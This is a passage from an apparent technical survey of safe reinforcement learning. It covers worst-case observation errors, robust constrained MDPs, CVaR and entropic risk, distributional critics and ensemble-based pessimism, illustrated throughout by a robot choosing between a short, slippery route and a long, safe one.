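Here ε is the largest permitted observation error and C_m is the highest cost of a single step. L measures how sharply the policy reacts to its observations, so an error of size ε can shift at most a share Lε of the action probabilities. The last factor contains p_s, the highest chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step, over all states and actions. The discount factor γ sets the horizon, which matters because an early mistake can lead to many costly steps later.

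With a single decision, γ is zero and the bound becomes d + 2LεC_m p_s. For the robot without a moisture sensor, p_s is 0.02. An error that makes it always take the short route shifts half of its action probabilities, so Lε is at least 0.5. The bound is then at least 0.03 falls per trip, compared with a true rate of 0.02.

The bound is much looser in long tasks. At γ = 0.99 and Lε = 0.01, it allows an extra cost of more than 980 times C_m, which is uninformative because the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 times C_m. At Lε = 0.001, the extra cost is about 28 times C_m, which is at least informative. The probability of entering an unsafe state, p_s, barely changes this second figure, which is 27.6 if p_s is 0 and 27.9 if p_s is 1. Avoiding unsafe states may still help a real agent a great deal, but this bound doesn't capture that benefit.

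### What the worst errors did to trained agents

Liu and colleagues tested simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots on two tasks. In the run task, agents earn reward for speed and incur costs if they break a speed limit or cross a boundary. In the circle task, they earn reward for moving around a circle but have to stay inside a region smaller than the circle. The agents learned with a version of PPO-Lagrangian that used the PID controller described earlier.

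The table gives averages for the car over 5 training seeds and 50 episodes, with ε = 0.05. Rewards are measured without any attack, and each cost is the highest under three kinds of attack.

| Errors or penalty during training | Run: reward | Run: cost under attack | Circle: reward | Circle: cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 561 | 184 | 447 | 89 |
| Random errors | 557 | 184 | 430 | 95 |
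| Smoothness penalty | 534 | 14 | 436 | 126 |
| Cost-maximising errors | 506 | 0.02 | 270 | 9.0 |
| Reward-maximising errors | 498 | 0.04 | 275 | 2.2 |

Without an attack, the undefended car on the run task had a cost of 0.16. The attack raised the cost to 184 and the reward from 561 to 625. Training on random errors did not help, presumably because random errors rarely point in the direction that misleads the policy most. The smoothness penalty helped on the run task, but on the circle task the cost was higher than with no defence.

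Worst-case training worked much better. At each step, an algorithm searches for the most harmful permitted observation by following gradients through the policy and a learned estimate of future cost or reward. The agent acts on that observation, and the Lagrangian method then updates the policy as usual. The permitted error starts small and grows, because strong early attacks would keep the agent from exploring.

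This reduced the reward by about 10% on the run task and 40% on the circle task. The robot with the moisture sensor would also lose reward. If an error could turn either reading into the other, the robot could take the short route at most half the time after either reading. It would then earn 8 instead of 9.90, no more than a robot with no sensor.

In theory, a policy that stays within budget under the cost-maximising error is safe under every permitted error. But the search for that error is only approximate. On the circle task, the car trained against cost-maximising errors had a cost of 1.4 under them and 9.0 under reward-maximising ones, which would be impossible if the search had found the true maximum. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover these agents.

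Unlike ordinary sensor faults, the attacks also use the agent's own networks to find its weak points. A cruder attack, which tries to change the car's actions as much as possible in risky states, raised the cost on the run task to only 3.7. The figure of 184 measures how bad an error of that size could be, and ordinary faults are probably far milder.

A smudge, however, persists from frame to frame. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) study errors that are linked over time: each error can differ from the previous one only by a limited amount, and the limit grows as errors accumulate. Their method trains a cost estimate that assumes, at every step, the most costly action that a permitted error could provoke, so training doesn't require running an attack. (The printed training formula takes the least costly action, presumably by mistake.) The method also makes the rewards harder for an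 attacker to predict. Across four tasks, it reduced the cost under attack by a factor of up to 191. Such ratios become huge when the lower cost is close to zero. By the same measure, worst-case training reduced the car's cost on the run task more than 9,000-fold.

### Why reward is a poor warning signal

Operators can often monitor an agent's speed or progress continuously, while its cost may stay at zero until it hits something. However, changes in reward do not reliably reveal an attack. When the undefended car was attacked, its reward rose by 11% on the run task but fell by at least a third on the circle task under the two strongest attacks. For a drone on the run task, the cost-maximising attack raised the cost from 0 to 79 while the reward went from 346 to 340. An alarm for low reward would catch the attacks on the car in the circle task but miss those on the car and the drone in the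 run task.

An alarm for high reward makes some sense, because an average reward above that of the best safe policy proves that the agent is over budget. But in a real task, nobody knows the best safe policy's average reward. Liu and colleagues add that people may notice a vehicle that fails to arrive on time, but are less likely to treat an early arrival as a fault.

### Dynamics that may have changed

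The camera can also be accurate while the environment responds differently, as when the rubber on the robot's feet wears smooth. A robust constrained MDP allows for this with a set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise min J(π, P) subject to max J_C(π, P) ≤ d

where the minimum and the maximum both range over the models P in 𝒫. The set usually contains every model whose probabilities, for each state and action, lie within a distance ρ of a nominal model such as a simulator.

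Suppose the robot's designers expect some wear and allow for a fall rate of up to 5% on the short route. In the worst case the robot falls 0.05q times per trip, so it can take the short route on at most 20% of trips and earns 6.8 instead of 8. If wear then raises the fall rate to 4%, this robot falls 0.008 times per trip and stays within its budget, while the robot that takes the short route half the time falls 0.02 times per trip, twice its budget.

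Lagrangian methods lose their theoretical support here because the worst model may differ from policy to policy, and between reward and cost. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* shows this with two states, which we can call home and away. The agent earns 1 for each step at home but must spend some time away. When it tries to leave home, it succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%, and it always returns after one step. The worst case for the reward is 75%, because the agent then spends the most time away, while the worst case for the constraint is 25%.

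With γ = 0.5 and a required discounted time away of 0.1, the paper's formulas give 1.727 as the best guaranteed reward and 1.755 as the Lagrangian bound. An agent with memory could guarantee 1.755 by choosing at random, once at the start, either to try to leave at every opportunity (with probability 45%) or never to try. To match its visit frequencies, a memoryless agent would have to try to leave 37% of the time if attempts succeed at the higher rate and 42% of the time if they succeed at the lower one, and it doesn't know which rate applies.

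*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) proves more generally that policies that depend only on the current state can be suboptimal in these problems. In the paper's example, the agent first receives, at random, either one unit of reward or one unit of a second good, and it needs at least one unit of the second good on average. It then chooses which of the two to collect next. If it remembers what it received, it can take the other and always end up with one of each. If it doesn't, and the probability of the first outcome may be off by ρ/2 in either direction, the most reward it can guarantee while meeting the requirement is 1 − ρ. Giving the policy its remaining budget as an extra input solves this problem.

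### Algorithms for robust constraints

Several recent algorithms avoid multipliers that have to adjust during training. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them. At each update, the algorithm compares the worst-case loss on the main task, divided by a large constant, with the largest worst-case constraint violation, and reduces whichever is larger. In practice, it repairs a violated constraint first and improves the reward once the constraints hold.

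If the designer knows the margin by which the best policy satisfies the constraints, the number of updates grows as 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted shortfall from the best result. Without that knowledge, the number grows as 1/ε⁴, and the policy may violate its constraints by up to ε. In a test where a swimmer moves between six islands with worse whirlpools downstream, the method was the only one in the main comparison to find a policy within the limit. It took 49 seconds, compared with 191 to 290 seconds for an earlier algorithm that uses binary search.

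Ganguly and Ghosh's version, which tracks the remaining budget, came with the first guarantee on how much data is enough for such problems. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of states and actions, to 1/ε² and to the fifth power of the episode length, so an episode twice as long needs about 32 times the data. The proof requires a simulator that can start from any state. For limits on long-run average cost, *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) proves that the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴, or as 1/ε⁶ without the assumption that some policy meets the constraints with room to spare.

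The algorithm in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* also alternates between constraints and reward, and it keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. One of its tests closely resembles the robot's choice. An agent crosses a grid by a short path beside obstacles or by a longer, safer one. Its moves never fail in training, but in the test it sometimes slips. The robust algorithm learned the longer path, while an ordinary one learned the shortest. The robust algorithm's guarantee includes an error that grows with the size of the set 𝒫 and that training cannot remove. Public review revealed that the first version of the paper had omitted this error.

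A limit on total cost can also allow one severe event if the other steps are harmless. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) instead limit the highest cost along a trajectory. They prove that this constraint can produce a duality gap even when the dynamics are known exactly, and they solve a substitute problem whose solution violates the limit by at most a chosen ε. However, when outcomes are random, their formula averages over the next states before taking the maximum. A 2% chance of a fall therefore counts as 0.02, so for a single decision such as the robot's, the peak-cost constraint is the same as the total-cost constraint.

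### A patch that lies outside both sets

Neither approach handles the shiny patch well. The state-adversarial MDP assumes that the true state is familiar and only the observation is wrong, which fits the smudge but not the patch. The robot that trained against swapped sensor readings takes the short route half the time, so on the patch it falls on 20% of trips, as often as the coin-tossing robot.

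Smoothness can even make matters worse. If the patch is so faint that it changes the image by less than ε, the robot treats the change as an error, because every image that differed this little in training came from a familiar floor. A policy with L = 0 is immune to corrupted observations only because it ignores all observations, including correct ones.

The robot that allowed for a 5% fall rate does better on the patch, but it still falls on 8% of trips, eight times its budget. To cover a 40% rate, its designers would have had to include that rate in the set beforehand. The robot would then take the short route on 2.5% of trips and earn 6.1, on dry floors as well as on the patch, because it would assume the worst case everywhere.

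The choice of distance also affects which falls the set of models allows. Suppose the patch appears on the long route, where the robot never fell in training. If the designers use KL divergence, as Ganguly and colleagues do in their experiments, every model in the set gives a fall there zero probability, however large the radius ρ. This is because any model that allows an event the nominal model rules out is infinitely far from it. Total variation distance allows such falls at a rate of up to ρ. But once ρ exceeds 0.01 for both routes, even the long route may break the budget, and no policy satisfies the constraint.

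## Risk-sensitive objectives: weighting the bad outcomes

A robust constraint requires designers to decide in advance how far the fall rate could rise, but a risk-sensitive objective does not. The agent learns from ordinary experience but gives bad outcomes more weight than their frequency alone would, so it is already cautious when they become more frequent. This caution helps on the shiny patch, but only if the robot fell at least once in training.

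### Variance, exponential utility and CVaR

On dry floor, the short route returns 10 on 98% of trips and −40 on the other 2%. Its mean is 9 and its variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × 50² = 49. The long route always returns 6. The simplest way to make the robot averse to risk is to subtract a multiple k of the variance from the mean:

E[G] − k Var[G]

The robot then takes the long route if k is above 3/49, or about 0.06. But a variance penalty also lowers the score of a route whose returns are sometimes unusually high. Suppose a third route returned 10 on 98% of trips and 60 on the rest. Its mean would be 11 and its variance 49, so at k = 0.2 it would score 1.2. The robot would choose the long route, with its certain return of 6, even though the third route never returns less than 10.

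Exponential utility doesn't have this fault. It dates from the beginnings of the field, which *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces to Howard and Matheson in 1972. The agent maximises

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)]

which people also call entropic risk. For small β this is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, and as β grows it approaches the worst possible return. At β = 0.1 the short route's average exponential is 0.98 × e⁻¹ + 0.02 × e⁴ ≈ 1.45, so its score is about −3.7 and the robot takes the long route. The two routes score the same at β ≈ 0.05.

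Every outcome counts here, but the weights grow so fast as outcomes get worse that extremely rare outcomes can dominate. At β = 0.1, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a return of −400, which is too small to estimate from data, would lower the short route's score from −3.7 to about −124. The emergency controller of Lin and colleagues uses a criterion from the same family with a more natural scale. It adds up the logarithms of the chances of staying safe at each step, and the average of the exponential of that sum is the probability of staying safe throughout.

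Most recent work uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It improves on an older measure, value at risk (VaR), which is only the return at the edge of that fraction. The short route's 5% VaR is 10, because only 2% of trips are worse, and it would still be 10 if every fall destroyed the robot. CVaR takes the size of the loss into account. In a typical hundred trips, the worst five are two falls and three ordinary trips, so the 5% CVaR is (2 × (−40) + 3 × 10) / 5 = −10. For any α of at least 2%, it is

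CVaR_α = 10 − 1/α

This gives 8 at α = 50% and the ordinary mean of 9 at α = 100%. The long route scores 6 at every α, so the robot takes it whenever α is below 25%. CVaR leaves out everything above the tail, so the 5% CVaR would not change if the better half of trips returned 1,000 each.

### The same number as a worst case

CVaR has a second definition, called its dual form, which explains why it can protect an agent in a changed environment. Let outcome i have probability pᵢ and return gᵢ, and let an adversary multiply each probability by a weight wᵢ. Then

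CVaR_α = min Σ pᵢwᵢgᵢ, where 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1/α and Σ pᵢwᵢ = 1

Averaging over the worst fraction α gives outcomes in that fraction the weight 1/α and all others the weight 0, except that an outcome on the boundary gets a weight in between. The adversary can't lower the mean any further, because the worst outcomes already have the largest permitted weight, and moving weight from them to better ones would raise the mean.

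At α = 5% the largest weight is 20. The adversary raises the chance of a fall from 2% to 40% and leaves 60% for ordinary trips, which gives a mean of 0.4 × (−40) + 0.6 × 10 = −10. The fall rate on the shiny patch is also 40%, so the robot treats the short route on dry floor as if the patch were always there. When the patch appears and the network responds to it as it does to dry floor, the robot takes the long route and doesn't fall.

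The leaking pipe is an even better case for CVaR. The leak made the floor wet every day instead of one day in twenty, and giving wet days a weight of 20 has exactly the same effect. The leak can't be detected from any single image, but the risk-averse robot doesn't need an alarm because it was already taking the long route.

A larger α can still lead to the right choice. At α = 20%, the adversary can raise the fall rate only to 10%, but that is above the 8% at which the routes break even. The robot therefore takes the long route, even though its estimate of the short route's value is 5 and the patch has lowered the true value to −10.

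This caution lowers the average return on dry floor from 9 to 6, so it raises the average return over all trips only if the patch is present on more than about 16% of them.

Entropic risk also has a dual form. In it, the adversary may choose any probabilities that don't make an impossible outcome possible, but incurs a penalty equal to their KL divergence from the original probabilities, divided by β. At β = 0.1, the adversary's best choice is a fall rate of about 75%.

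### One trip or a hundred

So far the return has covered a single trip. For a robot that makes many trips, applying CVaR to the total return is called static risk. The robot could also apply CVaR one trip at a time, starting from the last. It would calculate the 5% CVaR of the last trip's return, add that as a certain value to the return of the trip before, take the CVaR of the sum, and so on back to the first trip. The table compares the two methods for a robot that takes the same route every time, without discounting.

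| Trips | Short route: 5% CVaR of the total | Short route: 5% CVaR step by step | Short route: entropic risk, β = 0.1 | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 | −3.7 | 6 |
| 10 | 33 | −100 | −37 | 60 |
| 100 | 729 | −1,000 | −373 | 600 |

Over 100 trips, the static measure favours the short route because good and bad luck largely cancel out, and even the worst 5% of runs contain only 5.4 falls on average. The measure no longer protects the robot on the patch, where it would fall about 40 times in 100 trips. With step-by-step CVaR or entropic risk, the robot keeps to the long route however many trips it makes.

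This is explained by a result in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015), which proves that the static CVaR equals the worst mean an adversary can produce by multiplying the transition probabilities at every step, provided the product of the multipliers along any trajectory is at most 1/α. At α = 5%, that product can't exceed 20 over the whole run, so the adversary can't make the worst happen at every step. A permanent leak far exceeds this limit, making a run with 40 falls and 60 safe trips about 10³⁹ times as likely as it was before the leak.

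Chow and colleagues cite an earlier result by Osogami (2012) that applying a risk measure such as CVaR at each step is equivalent to solving a robust MDP whose adversary chooses anew at every step, with no shared limit. This covers the permanent leak, but it is very conservative, since the agent plans as if the worst could happen every time. In the example, the robot acts as if it would fall on 40% of all future trips. That assumption is right if the change is permanent, but far too pessimistic if falls are independent bad luck.

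Static CVaR is also time-inconsistent: a plan that is best at the start may not be best later under the same measure. For the robot in the table, the short route has the higher CVaR before the first of 100 trips, 729 to 600. Before the last trip, with only that trip left to consider, the long route has the higher CVaR, 6 to −10.

Dynamic programming, the backward calculation behind most reinforcement learning, relies on later decisions agreeing with earlier ones, so it doesn't work directly for static CVaR. One solution uses yet another formula for it:

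CVaR_α = max over y of { y − E[max(y − G, 0)] / α }

For a fixed target y, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below the target. An ordinary algorithm can do this if the state includes the reward collected so far. But the resulting behaviour can become less cautious after a run of falls, even though the falls might be a sign that the floor has changed. With a target of 750, a robot that has fallen six times in 99 trips has a total of 690 and can't reach the target on its last trip. Every further point reduces the shortfall by the same amount, so the robot maximises its average reward and takes the short route.

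### A popular method that was not optimal

Rewards collected so far can take any value, which makes them awkward to add to the state. Chow and colleagues instead tracked the current risk level α, a number between 0 and 1. After each transition, the algorithm multiplies α by the weight the adversary gave that transition. Many later algorithms adopted this method because Chow and colleagues had apparently proved that it finds the best policy.

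*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that a dynamic programming decomposition of CVaR can overestimate the best achievable value. In its counterexample, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it can accept 0 or take a gamble with a 40% chance of losing 50 and a 60% chance of winning 100. In the second, it receives 10 and has no choice to make. With α = 50%, CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes, so accepting 0 gives a CVaR of 0 and gambling gives −14. The best achievable value is 0, but the method returns 4.

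The method gets the order of the choices wrong. In reality the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the worst weights for it, but the method lets the agent respond to the weights. In that game, which is easier for the agent, the adversary's best weights put 60% on the first state, where the agent's risk level becomes 0.6. At that level, the gamble and the certain 0 both score 0, so the algorithm may well pick the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14. Finer numerical approximation doesn't fix this error.

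The method does give the right CVaR for a fixed policy, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed for eight years. Hau and colleagues also examined a similar method for entropic value at risk, the worst mean over all distributions within a KL divergence of −log α from the original (about −33 for the short route at 5%). That method gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. Algorithms that track the reward collected so far are unaffected, and a correct version of the method exists for plain VaR.

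Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, identify a further problem: no single policy of the kind this method produces can be optimal for every risk level in an MDP they construct, because the actions required at different starting levels conflict. The method had appealed partly because one calculation would produce a policy for every risk level. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

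### Learning from the worst trips

Many practical algorithms avoid dynamic programming and estimate from samples how CVaR changes with the policy. The agent collects N trajectories with returns Rᵢ, finds the return q̂ at the edge of the worst fraction α, and changes its policy in the direction

(1/αN) Σ (Rᵢ − q̂) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the first sum includes only trajectories with Rᵢ ≤ q̂. The factor Rᵢ − q̂ is negative for the worst trajectories, so the update makes their actions less likely.

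This wastes most of the data. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips, half on each route, and falls ten times. At α = 5%, the worst 50 trips are the ten falls and 40 trips on the long route, so q̂ is 6. The long-route trips then have a factor of zero, so the robot learns only from the ten falls. In a batch of 100 trips with 50 on the short route, there is a 36% chance that the robot never falls. The worst five trips are then all on the long route, and the robot learns nothing.

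A subtler problem is that the learner may never train on successful strategies. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this blindness to success. Their test is close to the robot's choice. An agent in a maze earns 16 points for reaching a goal and loses a point per step, up to 32 points. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short path has the higher mean return, but the long path has the higher CVaR. The standard algorithm learns only from the worst 5% of episodes, which are almost always those in which the agent met a guard or never reached the goal. It never learned the long path because the rare episodes in which the agent happened to take that path successfully were left out.

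They also show that such a trap is hard to escape. If the worst 25% of outcomes under the current policy all have the same return, an algorithm with α = 5% and batches of 400 has less than a one in ten million chance of making progress in a million updates.

Their own algorithm starts with α = 1, so that the agent first learns to reach the goal, and then gradually lowers α. It also makes dangerous conditions more common during training, for instance by posting the guard more often, and corrects the calculation for the changed frequencies. The agent did learn the long path. Changing how often dangers occur requires control over the training environment, and designers can only do it for dangers they have thought to include.

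Later methods try to use every trajectory without such control. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes one that caps each return at the tail's edge and maximises the average capped return. Luo and Delage's own method relies on CVaR being the average of the VaRs at all levels below α. Dynamic programming does work for VaR, so the agent can learn those values from all its data. In their tests, this greatly improved on the standard algorithm.

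### Learning the whole distribution

An ordinary critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, outputs only the mean return. In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the whole distribution of returns. It uses the same recursion, in which the return from a state and action is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state, but each return is a random quantity.

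Critics often represent the distribution by its quantiles. To learn the 5% quantile, the critic's training loss penalises estimates that are too high 19 times as heavily as estimates that are too low. The loss is then lowest where 5% of returns lie below the estimate. With enough quantiles, the agent can calculate the CVaR of any action without first collecting a batch of very bad outcomes. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) instead uses a formula to calculate CVaR from the critic's predicted distribution, and gives the policy α as an input so that people can adjust its caution after training.

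The number of quantiles limits which accidents the critic can represent. In their experiments, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, used critics with 16 evenly spaced quantiles. The most extreme of these lies about 3% from the end of the distribution. If such a critic learned its quantiles exactly, a 2% chance of a fall would leave no trace in any of them. (The smoothed loss used in practice would probably leave a faint one.)

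An agent that picks the action with the best CVaR at every step may converge to neither the best static policy nor the best step-by-step one. Lim and Malik found examples of this in 2022, according to *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024).

### A limit on the tail of the cost

CVaR can also replace the average in a constrained MDP. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, require the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes to stay within the budget d. Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, predicts the mean Q and the variance V of the future cost, assumes a normal distribution, and estimates the CVaR as

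Q + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α) √V

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. At α = 5%, this is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. The Lagrange multiplier then responds to this estimate instead of the average cost.

Suppose the budget in the two-route problem is still 0.01 falls per trip but now applies to the 5% CVaR. If the robot takes the short route with probability q, it falls on a share 0.02q of trips, and the adversary can multiply this by 20. The constraint is therefore 0.4q ≤ 0.01, so the robot takes the short route on 2.5% of trips and earns 6.1. On the patch it falls on 1% of trips, which equals the budget. A robust constraint that allows for a fall rate of 40% gives the same figures, but here the designers didn't have to consider the patch when they chose α.

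That calculation uses the true CVaR. A formula that assumes normally distributed costs would underestimate it, because a normal distribution fits rare, severe accidents worst. The short route's cost has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the normal formula gives 0.31 at α = 5%, where the true value is 0.4, and 0.36 at α = 2%, where the true value is 1.

A follow-up paper, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), tested this on a toy problem in which spies' missions bring in information but leave traces. Spies who bring in too little have to retire early, which gives the distribution of total cost two peaks. The version with a Gaussian critic stayed within the cost limit only when α was about 0.7 or more. A version with a quantile critic stayed within it at every α tested.

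However, the multiplier depends on the critic's estimate. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too low and the agent violates the constraint, as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out. An agent may also be too cautious, avoiding anything uncertain and never discovering that it was safe. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore adds a second policy to WCSAC, used only to gather data, which favours actions that might have a high reward and a low cost.

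### Safe on average in new layouts

Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the tails are in practice. They trained five standard algorithms, including CPO and three Lagrangian methods, on simulated robots that have to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. The cost budget was 25 per episode. They tested each final policy in 100 episodes, each with a new arrangement of goals and hazards. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. On the easiest task, CPO's mean cost of 19 was within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

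Four tail-aware training methods, including a multiplier that tracked the CVaR of recent episodes and a quantile critic, did not solve this on the same task. As the penalties increased, the robots stopped reaching their goals, yet the worst tenth of episodes still had a cost above about 130.

The results were much better for simulated runners with a speed limit. The team's main algorithm, which penalises the CVaR of the cost, kept the tail within budget in every training run on three of four such tasks. WCSAC did so on two. But a variant of the main algorithm that penalised the average cost was also safe on both tasks where the team tried it, so CVaR alone can't explain the results. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the task matters more. A runner can be fast and stay within the limit in nearly every episode, whereas in one of the button-pressing tasks only 7% of episodes were within budget.

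The test layouts were new to the robots but came from the same generator as the training layouts, so the distribution had not shifted. Risk-averse training therefore failed to control the worst outcomes in these navigation tasks even under the conditions it was designed for. A real shift, such as slippery ground, would add a further difficulty.

### Outcomes that never occurred in training

Now suppose the robot trained in a simulator that did not model slipping. In the simulator, the short route returns 10 on every trip, so its variance is zero, its entropic risk is 10 at every β, and its CVaR is 10 at every α. The robot takes the short route no matter how risk-averse its objective is, and outside the simulator it falls on the patch 40% of the time.

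Risk aversion reweights the outcomes an agent has seen but cannot add new ones. In the dual form, the adversary multiplies probabilities, and any multiple of zero is zero, so, as Godbout and Durand note, its changes affect only events that already had some probability. A critic that assumes a normal distribution does put some probability on returns outside its data, but if the returns in that data never varied, the fitted distribution has no spread and gives other returns no probability.

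The patch could also appear on the long route, where the robot never fell. With a 40% chance of a fall, that route's average return would be 6 − 0.4 × 50 = −14. The robot that maximises its average return would still take the short route and earn 9. The risk-averse robot would take the long route and walk onto the patch every time, even with a smaller α.

A distributional critic gives the robot no warning either. Yang and colleagues define risk over aleatoric uncertainty only. The critic has learned a distribution with no spread for the long route, because nothing ever went wrong there. It may well predict the same narrow distribution for a shiny floor, so the prediction doesn't indicate whether the floor is safe or just new.

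## Pessimism about what the agent has not learned

Risk aversion can make the robot cautious about falls that occurred in training, but not about a floor it has never walked on. To be cautious there, it needs an estimate of how much it doesn't know. Pessimistic methods consider several models of the environment that all fit the data, and plan for the ones that predict worse outcomes.

### Caution about chance and caution about ignorance

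Suppose the robot has made 1,000 trips over dry floor on the short route and fallen 20 times. A 95% confidence interval for its fall rate there runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. The robot has never walked on the shiny patch, so any fall rate from 0 to 100% fits its data there. If it assumes the highest rate in each range, its average return on the short route is 8.6 over dry floor and −40 over the patch, compared with 6 on the long route. To maximise its average return, it takes the short route when the floor is dry and the long route when the short one would cross the patch.

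This robot is risk-neutral. If it knew that a floor caused falls on exactly 7% of trips, it would still take the short route, because that route's expected return is 6.5 and the alternative's is 6. The CVaR robot that trained in a simulator without slipping would refuse a known 7% risk, but it walks onto the patch because its data contain no falls.

The pessimistic robot also avoids the patch when it is on the long route, where the CVaR robot walked onto it every time. The worst value of that route is then 6 − 50 = −44, so the pessimistic robot takes the dry short route.

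### Planning for the worst plausible model

A robust MDP extends this to many steps. As with the robust constraints described earlier, the designer specifies which transition probabilities are plausible, using an uncertainty set 𝒫(s, a) for each state and action. Those constraints usually allow the same error everywhere, but if the sets shrink as data accumulate, the robot can be less cautious on the floor where it has more data.

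The value of a state is what the agent can guarantee from there on. It satisfies a worst-case version of the Bellman equation, the recursion that dynamic programming solves:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For each action, an imaginary adversary picks the distribution with the lowest expected value, and the agent then picks the action whose worst-case value is highest. An algorithm can start from any guess for V and repeatedly apply the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

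This works because the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere, an assumption called rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains how this assumption lets the classical algorithms carry over. Without it, the worst model for one state may rule out the worst model for another, so the states can't be solved separately. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) proves that the general problem is NP-hard.

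Rectangularity can make the agent too cautious. In a small MDP from Grand-Clément's notes, one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between them reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. But if each action has its own uncertainty set, the adversary can use p = 0 for the first action and p = 1 for the second, so the agent can't guarantee any chance of reaching the good state. Using a single uncertainty set for all the actions in a state forces the adversary to use the same p for both, and the MDP can still be solved.

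### Averaging over models instead

A Bayesian agent gives each plausible model m a probability, and maximises its average return over all of them:

pessimistic: maximise over π the minimum over m of J(π, m)
Bayesian: maximise over π the average over m of J(π, m)

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, compare pessimism with a Bayesian approach in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't gather more data until deployment. In their simplest test, the agent chooses between two arms 100 times. The first arm pays out half the time, and the dataset contains no trials of the second. A pessimistic agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chooses the first arm, however good the second is. The Bayesian agent briefly tries the second arm and then keeps whichever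 seems better. It loses a little reward when the second arm is worse but gains a lot when the second arm is much better.

They then built NEUBAY, a Bayesian algorithm for simulated control tasks. It was competitive with the leading pessimistic methods across 33 datasets and beat the best previous results on seven. It did best when the data came from poor policies, which makes sense, because an agent that stays close to bad data will also act badly.

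But an agent loses at most a little reward by trying the second arm, whereas the robot may fall when it tests the patch. A Bayesian agent decides whether to run that test by weighing how bad the outcome could be under its models and how probable that outcome is under them.

### Estimating ignorance with several networks

A neural network doesn't provide a set of plausible models, and even a distributional critic describes only the randomness in its training data. The usual remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights and often from different random resamples of the data. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses an ensemble to learn a safety filter, explains that the networks should converge to the same predictions where there are data and disagree elsewhere.

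Suppose five networks predict fall probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.24 on the patch. The mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.09. At 50 points per fall, the standard deviation is equivalent to 4.5 points. The table gives the value of the short route under three rules. The long route is worth 6.

| Rule | The five networks disagree as above | All five predict 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
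| Average over the networks | 7 | 9 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 2.5 | 9 |
| Worst network | −2 | 9 |

When the five networks disagree, the averaging robot takes the short route and the other two robots take the long one, which is the right choice. Even the most pessimistic network underestimates the true rate of 40%, but any estimate above 8% is enough to make a robot take the long route. When all five networks predict 2%, all three robots take the short route, so pessimism makes no difference.

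The averaging robot can still learn from a fall. If it falls on its first trip, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 0.24 model from 20% to 80%, which lowers the short route's estimated value on the next trip to about 0.2.

The worst-case rule here depends entirely on one network's prediction. If each network independently had a 20% chance of predicting danger, all five would miss it about a third of the time.

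Offline methods use these rules to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the learned model. A policy that trains on imagined experience learns to favour actions whose results the model overestimates. MOPO, described in the survey *World Models* (2026), subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's uncertainty from each imagined reward. SAC-N takes the lowest of several value estimates, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises this by taking the minimum over an uncertainty set built from the ensemble of estimates.

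Another option is to end an imagined rollout when the networks disagree. NEUBAY does this without any penalty, and typically plans 64 to 512 steps ahead. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout when the largest difference between any two networks exceeds a threshold. Without that rule, its method did worse than the policy it was supposed to improve. Plan2Explore, another method in the survey, instead uses disagreement to encourage exploration, by rewarding the agent for seeking it out.

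### Early tests on robots

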